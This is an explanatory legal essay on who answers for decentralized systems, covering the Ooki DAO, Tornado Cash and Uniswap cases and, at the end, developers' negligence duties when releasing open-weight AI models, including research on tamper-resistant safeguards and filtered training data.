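A lawsuit can't go ahead until the plaintiff has formally delivered, or "served", the papers to the defendant. Ooki DAO had no office or officers to receive them, so the CFTC put them into the "Help Chat Box", which the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group, describes as a pop-up messenger on the DAO's website. The CFTC also posted a notice in the forum. Judge William Orrick approved this method on 3 October 2022.

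The DeFi Education Fund, the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, and LeXpunK, a community of lawyers and developers, asked him to reconsider. They were amici curiae, or "friends of the court", who may offer arguments in a case without being parties to it. The DeFi Education Fund argued that the CFTC had to show its method was likely to reach the token holders who had voted.

Orrick rejected the challenge in *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022). When an association has named no agent to receive legal papers, California law normally requires the plaintiff to deliver them to a member and mail a copy to the association's last known address. Ooki DAO had no address, so Orrick applied a fallback rule that allows any method reasonably calculated to give actual notice. He relied on a 2002 appeals court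 decision that allowed a plaintiff to serve a business by email when the business had made itself reachable only that way. Ooki DAO had also limited how it could be reached, in its case to its website and perhaps its social media accounts.

Orrick also had good evidence that the papers had arrived. People discussed the lawsuit in the forum and on the DAO's Twitter account, and they held a snapshot vote in the forum on how to respond. As a precaution, Orrick had the CFTC serve Bean and Kistner, who still held tokens. On 20 December he declared the DAO served.

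### Why the DAO was a "person"

The amici compared suing the DAO, which they called a technology, to trying to hold the internet liable. But the DAO voted on how to answer the lawsuit, which a technology can't do. Orrick replied that the CFTC could have sued bZeroX for using the administrator keys to run the protocol, so it could sue the group that now held them. The National Law Review's *CFTC Ooki DAO Enforcement Action Update* quotes the agency making the same distinction between the protocol and the association that makes decisions about it.

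The Commodity Exchange Act applies to any "person", which it defines to include associations. Under California law, an unincorporated association is a group of two or more people who have joined by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose. They must also act under a common name in circumstances where fairness requires the law to recognize the group.

The amici disputed most of this definition. They said that people who vote differently at different times have not consented to anything together. Orrick answered that the required consent is to joining the group, and that anyone who didn't want a say in governing the DAO could sell the tokens. Andreessen Horowitz cited cases in which California courts had refused to treat street gangs as associations because the gangs had no lawful purpose. Orrick rejected the comparison because a trading business is legal if it follows the rules.

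On fairness, the judge wrote that the protocol was allegedly operating in violation of federal law and "someone must be responsible". This is the weakest part of the ruling. Even if someone must be responsible for a violation, that doesn't show that the token holders are. Their control of the keys is much better evidence, because it let them stop the trading. A DAO that had given up its keys would have a stronger defense than Ooki DAO did.

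Orrick stressed that he was deciding only whether the CFTC could sue and serve the DAO. Six months later, in the *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023), he applied the same definitions to liability and held that the DAO was a "person" that could violate the Act.

### What the judgment ordered

Because the DAO never appeared in court, Orrick entered a default judgment against it on 8 June 2023. He found three violations: running leveraged trades outside a registered exchange, taking customers' orders and money without registering, and failing to check customers' identities. The law allowed a penalty of $214,514 for each violation, for a total of $643,542. Under the court's *Judgment* (2023), the DAO may not offer such trades again without complying with the Act, and it may never trade on regulated markets or register with the CFTC. It also had to take down its website.

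The CFTC's head of enforcement, Ian McGinley, called the decision "precedent-setting" in a CFTC (2023) statement. That overstated its weight, because a district court's rulings don't bind other judges, and nobody had contested this case as a defendant would. Orrick had to assume that the CFTC's well-pleaded allegations were true, and he declined to adopt its proposed findings of fact. The amici argued about the law and disputed only one fact, whether the token holders' votes controlled the protocol. Orrick responded by citing his earlier ruling, which had also relied on the CFTC's allegations.

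He also wrote that the founders had admitted the unlawful trading in their settlement. In fact they had settled "without admitting or denying" the CFTC's findings, although they agreed that the agency could use those findings in its other cases. The law firm Proskauer expects later courts both to cite the decision and to distinguish it from the cases before them.

The judgment established who was responsible, but it could not fully stop the trading. Orrick wrote that removing the website might be the only way to give the injunction any effect, so he ordered any American web host or domain registrar that received notice of the judgment to take the site down too. But the smart contracts ran on at least three blockchains and would stay there after the site was removed, so a trader with enough technical skill could still call them directly.

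Collecting the fine posed a similar difficulty. The obvious source of money was the treasury, but releasing funds required a vote of token holders, and holders who had ignored the lawsuit had little reason to vote to pay the penalty. The CFTC's settlement with the founders had also barred Bean and Kistner, the only members it had identified by name, from making proposals or voting. The two people the agency could most easily have pressed to propose compliance were therefore unable to do so.

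This left room for an incapacitation gap, though a smaller one than immutable code would leave, because the token holders still had the keys and could have paused the contracts at any time.

### Does voting make someone a member?

The judgment is against the DAO alone. In the 2022 order, Orrick said it was "not clear" that the CFTC could make individual token holders pay money it sought from the treasury. But the CFTC had already taken a position on individual liability when it settled with the founders.

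The CFTC reasoned that a token holder who votes to affect a decision has joined the group that governs the protocol, and so is a member of the association. Under partnership law, each member of a for-profit association is personally liable for its debts. The CFTC considered Ooki DAO for-profit because it charged fees and had distributed revenue to its members. Bean and Kistner had voted, so the agency considered them liable for what the DAO did after the handover as well as for what their company did before it.

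One of the agency's commissioners objected. Mersinger (2022), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger*, accepted that the DAO could be charged as an association but not that voting made its members liable. She imagined two people who hold the same tokens while the DAO takes a single vote, on something unrelated to trading rules. The one who votes becomes liable for every violation the DAO commits, while the one who forgets to vote owes nothing. Even a holder who votes to start checking customers' identities would become liable, so a cautious holder would never vote.

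Mersinger's legal objection was that Congress had already specified when one person is liable for another's violation of the Act. An employer or other principal is liable for violations by its agents, a controlling person for those of the firm it controls, and an accomplice for a violation that he or she knowingly assists. Congress did not make people liable merely for being members of an organization. The CFTC took the rule that members are liable from two contract disputes and a slip-and-fall case, all between private parties. Mersinger thought it wrong for a government agency to impose penalties on that basis, and to announce the rule in a settlement without first asking for public comment.

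She would have charged Bean and Kistner as accomplices, because they had set up the DAO to run a business they knew well and kept advertising it. Accomplice liability seems a better basis for punishing the founders, since it depends on what they knew and did. It would reach few other holders, many of whom may have known little about the business. A regulator could still fine the DAO itself, but someone who had lost money would have to rely on whatever was in the DAO's treasury.

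Mersinger's legal objection has less force in a private lawsuit. The partnership rule grew out of claims for unpaid debts and injuries, and a lawsuit over money lost through a DAO's carelessness is that kind of claim.

### Private claims against token holders

Users of the bZx Protocol brought such a claim after a theft in November 2021, in which an attacker tricked one of the DAO's developers and gained access to the protocol's assets. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, they sued for negligence, arguing that the DAO was a general partnership, the default legal form when people run a business together without registering a company. In March 2023 a federal court in Southern California allowed the case to proceed. According to Proskauer, the ruling means that anyone who held the governance token at the relevant time could be jointly and severally liable for the DAO's wrongs. Under that kind of liability,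 a person with $50 worth of tokens could in principle owe the victims their entire loss.

The second case, *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, involved wealthier defendants. Lido lets people earn rewards for locking up ether to help secure the Ethereum network. Goldman writes in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes* that Andrew Samuels bought Lido's tokens on an exchange and sold them at a loss. He sued the DAO and four investment firms, claiming that the tokens were unregistered securities.

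In November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria allowed most of the case to continue. The Defiant's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions* quotes the rule he applied, that people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025) explains that Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly stayed in the case because Samuels had plausibly alleged that they took a meaningful part in governance. The judge dismissed Robot Ventures because Samuels had not alleged that it took any part.

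Andreessen Horowitz's crypto lawyer, Miles Jennings, called the decision a "huge blow" to decentralized governance, according to ForkLog, a crypto news site. He suggested that even posting in a forum might now make someone liable. That is a broad reading of a ruling about large investors who had allegedly helped manage the business, but Chhabria didn't say how much participation it takes to become liable.

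Both rulings came at an early stage, when a judge asks only whether the alleged facts, if true, would support a claim. Neither established that anyone was actually a partner. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Chhabria left the details of the Lido partnership for summary judgment or trial, when he would have a full record of the evidence.

The officials and judges therefore drew the line in different places:

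| Source | Who answers for the DAO | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|
| CFTC's settlement with the founders | Token holders who have voted | Agreed order, never tested in court |
| Orrick's 2022 order | The DAO, which seems to include holders who never vote | Preliminary ruling on service |
| Mersinger's dissent | The DAO, plus people who controlled or knowingly helped the violation | None |
| *Sarcuni* | Potentially anyone who held governance tokens at the time | Early ruling on the complaint |
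| *Samuels* | Investors who took a meaningful part in governance | Early ruling on the complaint |

Making every token holder liable removes the unfairness in Mersinger's example, because the person who forgot to vote is liable too. But it also makes people who had almost no influence responsible for the debts. The *Samuels* approach matches liability more closely to actual power, though it still gives a large investor a reason to stay silent.

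### Limited liability for DAOs

DAOs can avoid most of this uncertainty by registering as a legal entity, which lawyers call a "wrapper". According to Proskauer, a wrapper can sign contracts, open bank accounts and manage the treasury, and it generally protects members from the DAO's debts. Shulga (2023) wrote in *Ooki Dao Is a “Person” That Can Be Sued* that thousands of DAOs were watching the CFTC's case for clues about how the law would treat them.

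Wyoming has created two legal forms for DAOs in which membership alone doesn't make someone liable for the organization's debts. Since July 2021, a DAO has been able to register there as a kind of limited liability company. Since July 2024, a DAO with at least 100 members has also had the option of becoming a "decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association", which may run a business but may not pay out the profits as dividends.

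A company must have a registered agent in the state, so a plaintiff knows where to deliver the papers and doesn't need to serve them through a chat box. But the plaintiff usually can't collect from the members, even if the company's treasury is empty. Forming a company doesn't exempt the business from regulation or protect people from liability for their own wrongdoing. bZeroX was a limited liability company, and the CFTC still held Bean and Kistner personally liable because they controlled it.

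### Joint control and shared profit

In these cases, people who jointly govern a running system under a common name can form an association that a court may hold liable, even if they never registered it and do not seek a profit. If they also run the system as a business for profit, they risk being treated as partners, who are personally liable for its debts. Courts have gone further in accepting that the group is liable than in deciding which members must pay. Other laws may define the group differently. Under the House's CLARITY Act, for example, DAO voters would generally count as separate people unless they had agreed to act together.

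The rule wouldn't make partners of the lab, the modifier, the volunteer and the operator in the pharmacy case, because they never agreed to run anything together and only the operator stood to collect the rewards. If the agent had instead belonged to a DAO whose members voted on its instructions and divided its earnings, the injured customer could sue the DAO as a group. If the court followed *Sarcuni*, the customer could also try to collect from individual members, without proving which of them had proposed having the agent look for security flaws.

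## Tornado Cash and Uniswap: whether developers answer for code they released

Ooki DAO's members could have stopped their trading program at any time, because they held its keys. The developers of Tornado Cash, a program that hides where cryptocurrency came from, permanently gave up the keys to its central contracts. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on the program anyway, and prosecutors in two countries charged its developers. The developers of Uniswap, a program for exchanging tokens, had given up about as much control, but the investors who sued them lost.

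### The layers of Tornado Cash

Transfers on the Ethereum blockchain are public, so anyone who learns that an address belongs to you can look up everything it has paid and received. Judge Don Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. TREA*, explains how Tornado Cash hides the link between the sending and receiving addresses. A user sends 100 ether to a "pool" contract and gets a secret password. Later the user proves to the contract that they have a valid password, and the contract pays 100 ether to a different address. Every deposit in that pool is the same size, so an observer can't match a withdrawal to a deposit by its amount. The method needs many users, because if only one person is using the pool, their deposit and withdrawal are easy to match.

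Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev, Roman Semenov and other developers put Tornado Cash on Ethereum in 2019. At first they could still update the pool contracts. In 2020 they held what they called a "trusted setup ceremony", with more than 1,100 participants, and from then on nobody could change or remove the pools. The developers then announced a DAO and a token, TORN, whose holders could vote to add projects and change some optional features but could not alter the pools.

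| Layer | What it does | Who could change it after the ceremony |
|---|---|---|
| Pool contracts | Hold deposits and pay them out | Nobody |
| Website | Lets people use the pools without technical skill | Whoever ran it, which prosecutors say was the founders |
| Relayers | Pay the network's fee for a withdrawal | Each relayer, for its own service |
| Relayer registry | Lists relayers and collects a fee from them | It was changeable, unlike the pools |
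| DAO | Votes on new projects and optional features | TORN holders who had locked up their tokens |

A withdrawal costs a small fee in ether, which a new address doesn't have, and sending it some from an old address would link the two addresses. A relayer solves this by paying the fee and taking a cut of the withdrawal. It never holds the user's money, and anyone can become one by putting up some TORN. For most of these transactions, the registry also collects a fee and pays it to TORN holders who have locked up their tokens. Chainalysis, a blockchain analytics firm that later helped build the US case against Storm, ran a relayer in 2022 to earn fees, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

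After 2020, the founders couldn't keep a thief's money out of the pools. If prosecutors are right about the website, the founders could have closed it or added checks, which would have stopped users who didn't know how to call the contracts directly. They could also profit from their TORN tokens when relayers did more business.

By giving up control, the founders also gave up the power to help users. On 6 December 2026 Justin Drake and Antonio Sanso, researchers at the Ethereum Foundation, warned that attackers with ordinary computers might break the mathematics behind the passwords. Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, reports that they urged Tornado Cash users to withdraw. The four pools held about $444 million, according to CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026), and Drake said a single forged proof could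 drain them. Other programs with the same weakness can install a repair if their users vote for it, but nobody can repair the Tornado Cash pools. If a thief empties them, a depositor could hardly blame the founders for failing to fix the flaw in 2026, but might blame them for deciding in 2020 to make repairs impossible.

### The sanctions and *Van Loon*

On 8 August 2022 the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, blacklisted Tornado Cash, listing its website, a donation address and 37 smart contracts, at least 20 of them immutable. The Treasury alleged that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the program, including $600 million that the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organization, had stolen from the game Axie Infinity. The sanctions barred Americans from dealing with the contracts for any reason. One of the six users who sued, Tyler Almeida, had used Tornado Cash to donate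 to Ukraine's war effort without Russian hackers tracing the gift to him.

The Treasury relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president block "property" in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The trial judge sided with the Treasury. According to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, the judge reasoned that the contracts were property and that the DAO had an interest in them because they earned it revenue. The judge also gave special weight to OFAC's own definition of property.

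On 26 November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed that decision. It gave OFAC's definition no special weight, because the Supreme Court had recently told judges to interpret statutes for themselves. The court held that property has to be something a person can own, and an owner can keep other people out. Nobody, including the developers and the DAO, can keep anyone out of the immutable pools.

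OFAC's definition also covered contracts and services, so the court considered whether the pools were either. A contract needs at least two parties, and the court wrote that an immutable smart contract has "only one party in play" (quoted in inversecondemnation, 2024, a property-law blog). The court also thought the pools were closer to a tool for providing a service than to a service.

The two courts looked at different kinds of control. The trial judge gave weight to the DAO's income from the contracts, while the Fifth Circuit focused on whether anyone could exclude other users. The Fifth Circuit's approach fits the word "property" better, but it doesn't settle who is responsible, because a person can be at fault for releasing something they no longer own. Willett made a similar distinction when he wrote that the users were challenging sanctions on software, not sanctions on the people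 who abuse it. He also suggested that Congress might update the 1977 statute to cover mixers.

*Van Loon* gives developers an incentive to lock their code on the first day to protect it better from Treasury sanctions, even though a cautious developer would keep the ability to upgrade it in order to fix bugs and respond to thefts. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* points out that upgradeable contracts may be exposed to sanctions under the ruling, although some DAO legislation requires contracts to be upgradeable.

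No other appeals court has ruled on the point. OFAC took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list in March 2025, citing "novel legal and policy issues". The law firm Foley & Lardner notes that the Eleventh Circuit dismissed a parallel lawsuit that July, at both sides' request, because there was nothing left to decide.

### What the sanctions did to usage

The pools kept running, so researchers could observe what happens when a government can threaten a program's users but can't stop the program. Chainalysis measured a 68 percent fall in the money entering Tornado Cash in the 30 days after the listing. *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a 2024 staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found a lasting drop in transactions and in the variety of users. It also studied the businesses that assemble Ethereum's blocks. Some refused to include Tornado Cash transactions, but enough others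 kept including them for the transactions to go through.

In a 2025 study, Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone tracked Tornado Cash on three blockchains and found the same sharp decline in activity. Activity recovered only partly after the Treasury lifted the sanctions, which suggests that legal risk was not their only effect.

One likely reason is that Tornado Cash hides each user among the others. When cautious, law-abiding users leave, those who stay are easier to trace, which gives them a reason to leave too. The sanctions could therefore make the program less useful to criminals without blocking any deposits. But they probably also drove out the people with the least to hide, since North Korean hackers were already breaking American law and had less reason to obey, so a fall in total use doesn't show how much laundering stopped.

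Some use of the mixer continued. *A Hacker Who Stole $270 Million Is Moving It Into Tornado Cash* (Barrington, 2026) reports that the thief began moving tens of millions of dollars through it in November 2026, after two months of silence. The incapacitation gap was therefore partial, since the authorities could make the program much less popular, and much less useful for most users, but could not turn it off.

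### Alexey Pertsev's conviction in the Netherlands

Dutch police arrested Pertsev, who lived in the Netherlands, within days of the US listing. On 14 May 2024 a panel of judges convicted him of money laundering and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. News reports put the amount laundered at either $1.2 billion or $2.2 billion.

The court's reasoning had two parts. *Can Code Commit a Crime?*, from the DeFi Education Fund, reports how Pertsev's appeal lawyer, Judith de Boer, described the first at a conference. When someone deposits stolen funds, the code makes them harder to trace, and the court held that this is money laundering. De Boer summarized the ruling as treating the code as the criminal and then holding its author liable. She is an advocate for one side, and a less dramatic reading is that Pertsev committed the crime himself by offering people a means of concealment that worked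 as he had designed it.

The second part concerned his state of mind. The judges found that Pertsev "consciously accepted the significant chance" that criminal money was entering the system, according to the translation in Blockworks' *Alexey Pertsev found guilty of money laundering, faces 64 months in prison*. This standard requires less than knowing that a particular deposit was stolen, and any developer of a popular mixer who reads the news would probably meet it.

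De Boer compares the conviction to storming a car manufacturer's office because somebody used one of its cars for a getaway. The comparison is a little too favorable to her client, Pertsev, since cars aren't ordinarily used to hide the proceeds of a robbery. Her other objection is harder to answer. People still use the contracts, which can't be changed, and she asks whether Pertsev must answer "in eternity" for what strangers do with them. If the crime happens each time the code runs, he could go on committing it from prison. A court could avoid this by punishing only what he did while he still had a choice, such as designing the program without safeguards, or running and promoting it once he knew about the thefts.

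That would make the website central to the case, and the evidence about it is thin. L33tz's *Pertsev Appeal* relies on the recollections of Sjors Provoost, a Bitcoin developer who attended a preliminary hearing in 2025. According to Provoost, prosecutors had said that most transactions went through the website, over which the developers may have had some control. But they based this on 123 records from one relayer over one week. The defense objected that such a small sample might not be representative and did not show that criminals had used the site. Even a perfect sample would not change the fact that a thief blocked by the website could have used the contracts directly.

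The Dutch courts refused to release Pertsev after the conviction, then let him out under supervision in early 2025 to prepare his appeal. The appeal court in 's-Hertogenbosch hasn't announced a hearing date. At the 2026 conference, the panel's moderator hoped for a hearing in 2027.

### The charges against Roman Storm

On 23 August 2023 federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against Storm and Semenov. Semenov is still at large. Storm faced three counts of conspiracy, for money laundering, sanctions violations and operating an unlicensed money transmitting business. *Van Loon* did not eliminate the sanctions count, because the Lazarus Group was itself under sanctions, regardless of the status of the contracts it used.

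Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to dismiss the case before trial. His main argument against the third count was that a money transmitter has to control its customers' money, as a bank or a wire service does, and Tornado Cash never did. Much of the industry had read the Treasury's guidance that way. Prosecutors answered that the statute covers transferring funds "by any and all means", and that it is possible to transfer something without controlling it. They gave the examples of a USB cable, which transfers data, and a frying pan, which transfers heat.

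In September 2024 Failla refused to dismiss the charges and held that the statute doesn't require control over the funds. A frying pan transfers heat without controlling it, so the word "transfer" doesn't imply control. But the comparison doesn't show who is doing the transferring, since the pan's manufacturer isn't the one cooking with it. The prosecutors still had to prove that Storm was running a business and hadn't just once made a tool that other people used.

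The law treats a money transmitting business as unlicensed if it lacks a state license, if it hasn't registered with the Treasury, or if it moves money that the defendant knows comes from crime or is meant to support crime. In May 2025, after a change of policy at the Justice Department, prosecutors narrowed the count by dropping the registration clause and went to trial on the clause about criminal money. The name of the offense is therefore misleading in Storm's case, because the charge depended on what he knew about the money. Since the verdict, the law firm Mayer Brown has advised developers to find out whether they need a license. That is sensible, but a license wouldn't have been a defense to this charge.

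### What Storm knew and what he could do

Storm's trial began in July 2025 and lasted four weeks. Both sides agreed that he hadn't laundered any money himself, that he had learned criminals were using Tornado Cash, and that other people were using it lawfully. They disagreed about whether he was a willing participant in the crimes.

According to the prosecution, Storm ran a service that handled more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds, and he and his co-founders made over $12 million. They kept operating and promoting it after learning of the thefts, and chose not to add strong safeguards. On this view, Storm couldn't empty or freeze the pools because they were immutable, but he could have stopped supporting everything built around them.

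The defense described the program as finished software. It argued that users kept control of their money throughout, that the developers couldn't decide who used the pools or why, and that most of the funds had nothing to do with crime. Storm's lawyers said he had no agreement with any criminal, and they compared the program to encrypted messaging or a hammer, which people can also use for good or ill. They added that the developers had tried to keep bad users out by blocking visitors from some places and discussing other ways to restrict access.

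These two defenses conflict somewhat. If the developers could block visitors by location, they had some power over who used the website, and the jury could ask why they didn't use more of it. But punishing them for having tried would also be perverse, because a developer who added no safeguards could claim to have had no control.

On 6 August 2025, after most of a week of deliberation, the jury convicted Storm on the money transmitting count but couldn't agree on the other two. Mayer Brown infers that his argument about lack of control didn't persuade the jurors. That may be right, but they were never asked whether he had control, and after Failla's ruling they could convict without deciding that. The split is also hard to interpret, because the money transmitting and laundering counts both depended on what he knew. Some jurors may have accepted that he knowingly ran a business that moved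 stolen money, but doubted that he had agreed with anyone to conceal it.

### The motion for acquittal and the retrial

The conviction isn't secure. Failla has said that the "stability of the verdict is very much in play", and in September 2025 Storm asked her to set it aside, arguing that no rational jury could have convicted him on the evidence. According to DeFi Education Fund's *U.S. v. Storm* (2026), Storm argues in the motion that failing to prevent a bad act is different from agreeing to assist it. The fund supports the developers, but it describes the issue fairly, because conspiracy requires an agreement and most of what prosecutors said about missing safeguards describes an omission.

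Failla heard arguments on the motion in April 2026. That month Storm's lawyers cited a new Supreme Court decision in favor of Cox, an internet provider that record companies had sued over its customers' music piracy. The Court held that Cox wasn't liable for the piracy just because it provided a service that some customers misused. The decision helps Storm only by analogy, because it concerned civil liability for copyright infringement and internet access has a much wider range of uses than Tornado Cash.

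In March 2026 Jay Clayton, the US attorney in Manhattan, told the court that the government would retry Storm on the two counts that had divided the jury, and asked for an October date. Clayton had chaired the SEC when Hinman gave his speech on decentralization. In August, with the motion still undecided, Failla set the retrial for 26 April 2027. Storm could receive up to five years in prison on the existing conviction and up to 40 if a new jury convicts him on both remaining counts.

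### Protection for developers who hold no customer funds

While one office of the Justice Department was prosecuting Storm, the department's leaders announced that they would bring fewer cases like his. In April 2025, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote in a memorandum that the department "is not a digital assets regulator" and would stop charging people in the industry with purely regulatory violations. This change led prosecutors to drop the registration charge.

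On 21 August 2025, two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, then the acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, told an industry meeting that developers of neutral tools shouldn't be responsible for someone else's misuse if the developers had no criminal intent. He also said the department would not approve new charges under the clause used against Storm where software is truly decentralized, only automates transactions between users, and gives nobody else custody and control of the users' assets.

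These statements protect developers less than they seem to. They are policy, not law, so the next attorney general can withdraw them. The phrase "no criminal intent" also leaves the hardest question to the prosecutor, since the two sides at Storm's trial disputed his intent. Seven months after the speech, the department asked to retry him.

Developers have therefore turned to Congress, which hasn't passed either of two bills that would limit their liability. The Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act, which became part of the CLARITY Act, would not treat developers as money transmitters if they have neither the legal right nor the practical ability to move users' assets on their own. The Promoting Innovation in Blockchain Development Act would add a similar limit to the criminal statute that prosecutors used against Storm.

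Both bills would adopt the rule that Failla declined to read into the existing law. They'd be easy to apply to the pools, because the code shows whether anyone can take the deposits. A developer could publish a wallet or a trading program without fearing prosecution as an unlicensed bank. The objection is that custody is a narrow kind of control. A developer who can't touch the deposits may still run the website, collect the income and know that most of the current customers are thieves. Under these bills, prosecutors would have to charge that person with money laundering or with aiding a particular crime. Those charges take more proof, and the Storm jury's deadlock suggests the difference is large.

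### Why the investors who sued Uniswap lost

Six days after prosecutors announced the charges against Storm, Failla decided a civil case about Uniswap, another program on Ethereum. Uniswap lets people exchange one token for another without staff to match buyers with sellers. Users put pairs of tokens into a pool, and traders swap one for the other at a price that a smart contract sets from the amounts of each in the pool. Anyone can create a pool for any token, including a worthless one they have just invented.

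Nessa Risley and other investors bought tokens that turned out to be scams. In a typical scheme, the creators promote a token, wait for buyers to push up the price, and then withdraw the valuable half of the pool. The investors didn't know who the creators were, so in *Risley v. Uniswap* they sued Uniswap Labs, the company behind the program, along with its founder Hayden Adams, a related foundation and several investment firms.

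The investors relied mainly on two provisions of the securities statutes. One lets a person cancel a contract that was made or performed in violation of the law, and the other makes the seller of an unregistered security refund the buyer. Both require a close connection between the defendant and the sale. The investors argued that the defendants had this connection because they had written the smart contracts through which every purchase passed.

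Failla rejected this. She assumed for the sake of argument that the tokens were securities, but distinguished the general contracts that Uniswap's developers wrote from the contracts for particular tokens that the scammers wrote. The general contracts could carry out lawful trades and regularly did. She compared the lawsuit to suing the developer of a self-driving car instead of the person who used the car to break a traffic law or rob a bank.

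The comparison is persuasive for a car that works as it should, but it would be much weaker for one that hit a pedestrian, because the software could then be at fault. The Uniswap program had exchanged the investors' good tokens for bad ones exactly as they had instructed, and they didn't claim that a bug had caused their losses. *Risley* is therefore little help in deciding whether developers are liable when their own code is defective.

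Failla acknowledged that the investors had "an identifiable injury but no identifiable defendant", and she held that it was for Congress to close this accountability gap. Judge Orrick, by contrast, had written in the Ooki case that someone must be responsible, but he was dealing with a group that was running the business. Failla wasn't willing to make the developers pay merely because they were the only people the investors could find.

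In February 2025 the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, upheld her dismissal of the federal claims in a brief order that doesn't bind later courts. It sent the state-law claims back to her. These included a claim of helping the scammers commit fraud, which requires that a defendant knew of the fraud and substantially assisted it. Failla dismissed the state-law claims too in March 2026, reasoning that providing a marketplace where fraud can happen isn't the same as assisting it.

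### What separated the two outcomes

Control over the core code doesn't explain why the outcomes differed. By the time of the events in each case, neither Uniswap's developers nor Storm could change the central contracts, and neither held users' funds. In both cases, a company or its founders allegedly ran the program's most popular website. If losing control of the code were a complete defense, it should have protected Storm too.

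Part of the explanation is that the two cases involved different legal questions. The securities provisions in *Risley* applied to parties to a sale, and the developers weren't parties. The statute in Storm's case applied to people who run a business that transfers money, and Failla had held that it covers them even if they don't control the money. She could therefore decide both cases consistently without a general view about whether developers answer for their code.

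The function of each program also mattered. Tornado Cash concealed transfers, which is lawful, and Storm's lawyers said that most of the money did not come from crime, but thieves also need that concealment. Scammers on Uniswap needed buyers to believe false claims about a token, and Uniswap's code was not the source of those claims.

Another factor is what a developer knows about misuse and does after learning of it. Uniswap's developers knew in a general way that some tokens were scams, as anyone in the business did. Storm's own side says he came to know that criminals were using Tornado Cash. Prosecutors say he then kept the service going, promoted it and profited from it. Failla has yet to decide whether that is enough for a conviction.

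## Open-weight releases: what ordinary liability law asks of the original developer

Much of the case against Roman Storm concerned what he did after Tornado Cash's pools became immutable, such as promoting the program and profiting from it. If a lab does nothing more with a model after posting its weights, any liability for what strangers do with it must rest mostly on what the lab did before the release. Ramakrishnan expects ordinary injury law to govern most such cases in the United States for now, because legislatures have imposed few rules in advance, although California tried to add some with SB 1047.

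### What the lab loses and what it decides beforehand

A lab that publishes a model's weights can no longer recall the model or see how people use it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts this loss of visibility among the main misuse risks of open release. A company that runs its own model can mark the output as AI-generated, but users of an open model can run it without the marking or retrain it to remove the marking. Casper and colleagues note that open models tend to pass through more hands than closed ones, often in several countries, which makes it harder to work out who is accountable for a harm.

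The lab may also release a model's weights before anyone has found the most effective ways to draw out a dangerous ability, since a little fine-tuning or a better harness can make a model much more capable. The lab can later publish a warning and a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the dangerous version will keep it.

Before release, the lab can choose the training data and use training methods meant to make later tampering harder. It can tamper with a copy, as an attacker would, and test the result. It can also give a limited group access first and watch for unexpected uses before deciding whether to publish the weights. Casper and colleagues say this field is at an early stage and describe 16 unsolved problems. They write that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make harmful modification harder.

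A partial safeguard can still matter in court, because liability law doesn't require perfect safety. Lawyers for the pharmacy's customer would ask whether the lab could have released a safer model at a reasonable cost.

### An experiment with filtered training data

Developers can make a model safer by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, tested this approach, and Casper and colleagues, O'Brien among them, summarize the work. The team used a multi-stage filter to remove texts on topics related to biological risks before training. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model. Models trained on the filtered data knew significantly less about these topics, and the safeguard was more durable under tampering.

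The likely reason is that models acquire most of their core knowledge early in training, and that knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Retraining an ordinary model can bring back an ability that safety training had only suppressed, but a model trained on filtered data has less to bring back. If the proportion held, a lab that spent $50 million on computing would pay less than $500,000 for the filter. It would also lose useful material, since the filter removed many harmless documents.

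A second team, however, found filtering ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Differences between the filters may explain the conflicting results, but labs rarely publish enough about their filters to compare them. Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for simple tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests. It's also unclear whether a filter can remove knowledge of offensive hacking without removing knowledge of defensive security, because the two overlap so much. The experiment would therefore give the victim of a biological attack a better argument about safer design than it would give the pharmacy's customer.

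### Negligence: duty and breach

Under the Restatement of Torts, a summary of American law that courts often follow, people ordinarily have a duty to take reasonable care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm. Publishing weights is conduct, and the customer was physically hurt, so the lab would have that duty by default.

A judge can still make an exception on policy grounds before a jury hears the case. Car dealers, for example, don't have to check that buyers have valid driver's licenses. A lab could argue that publishing a general-purpose model is similar, since most people who download it do no harm. The customer might cite *United States v. Stevens*, in which Florida's Supreme Court held in 2008 that a holder of anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill.

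Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible to say, as some in the industry seem to, that developers owe no duty when other people misuse their models. But he accepts that the extent of the duty is unclear, and that courts may need to limit it so that developers can buy insurance and keep releasing useful models. A limit based on what the model can do seems sensible. A lab would then owe more care before publishing a model that matches experts at finding security flaws than before publishing one that mainly drafts emails.

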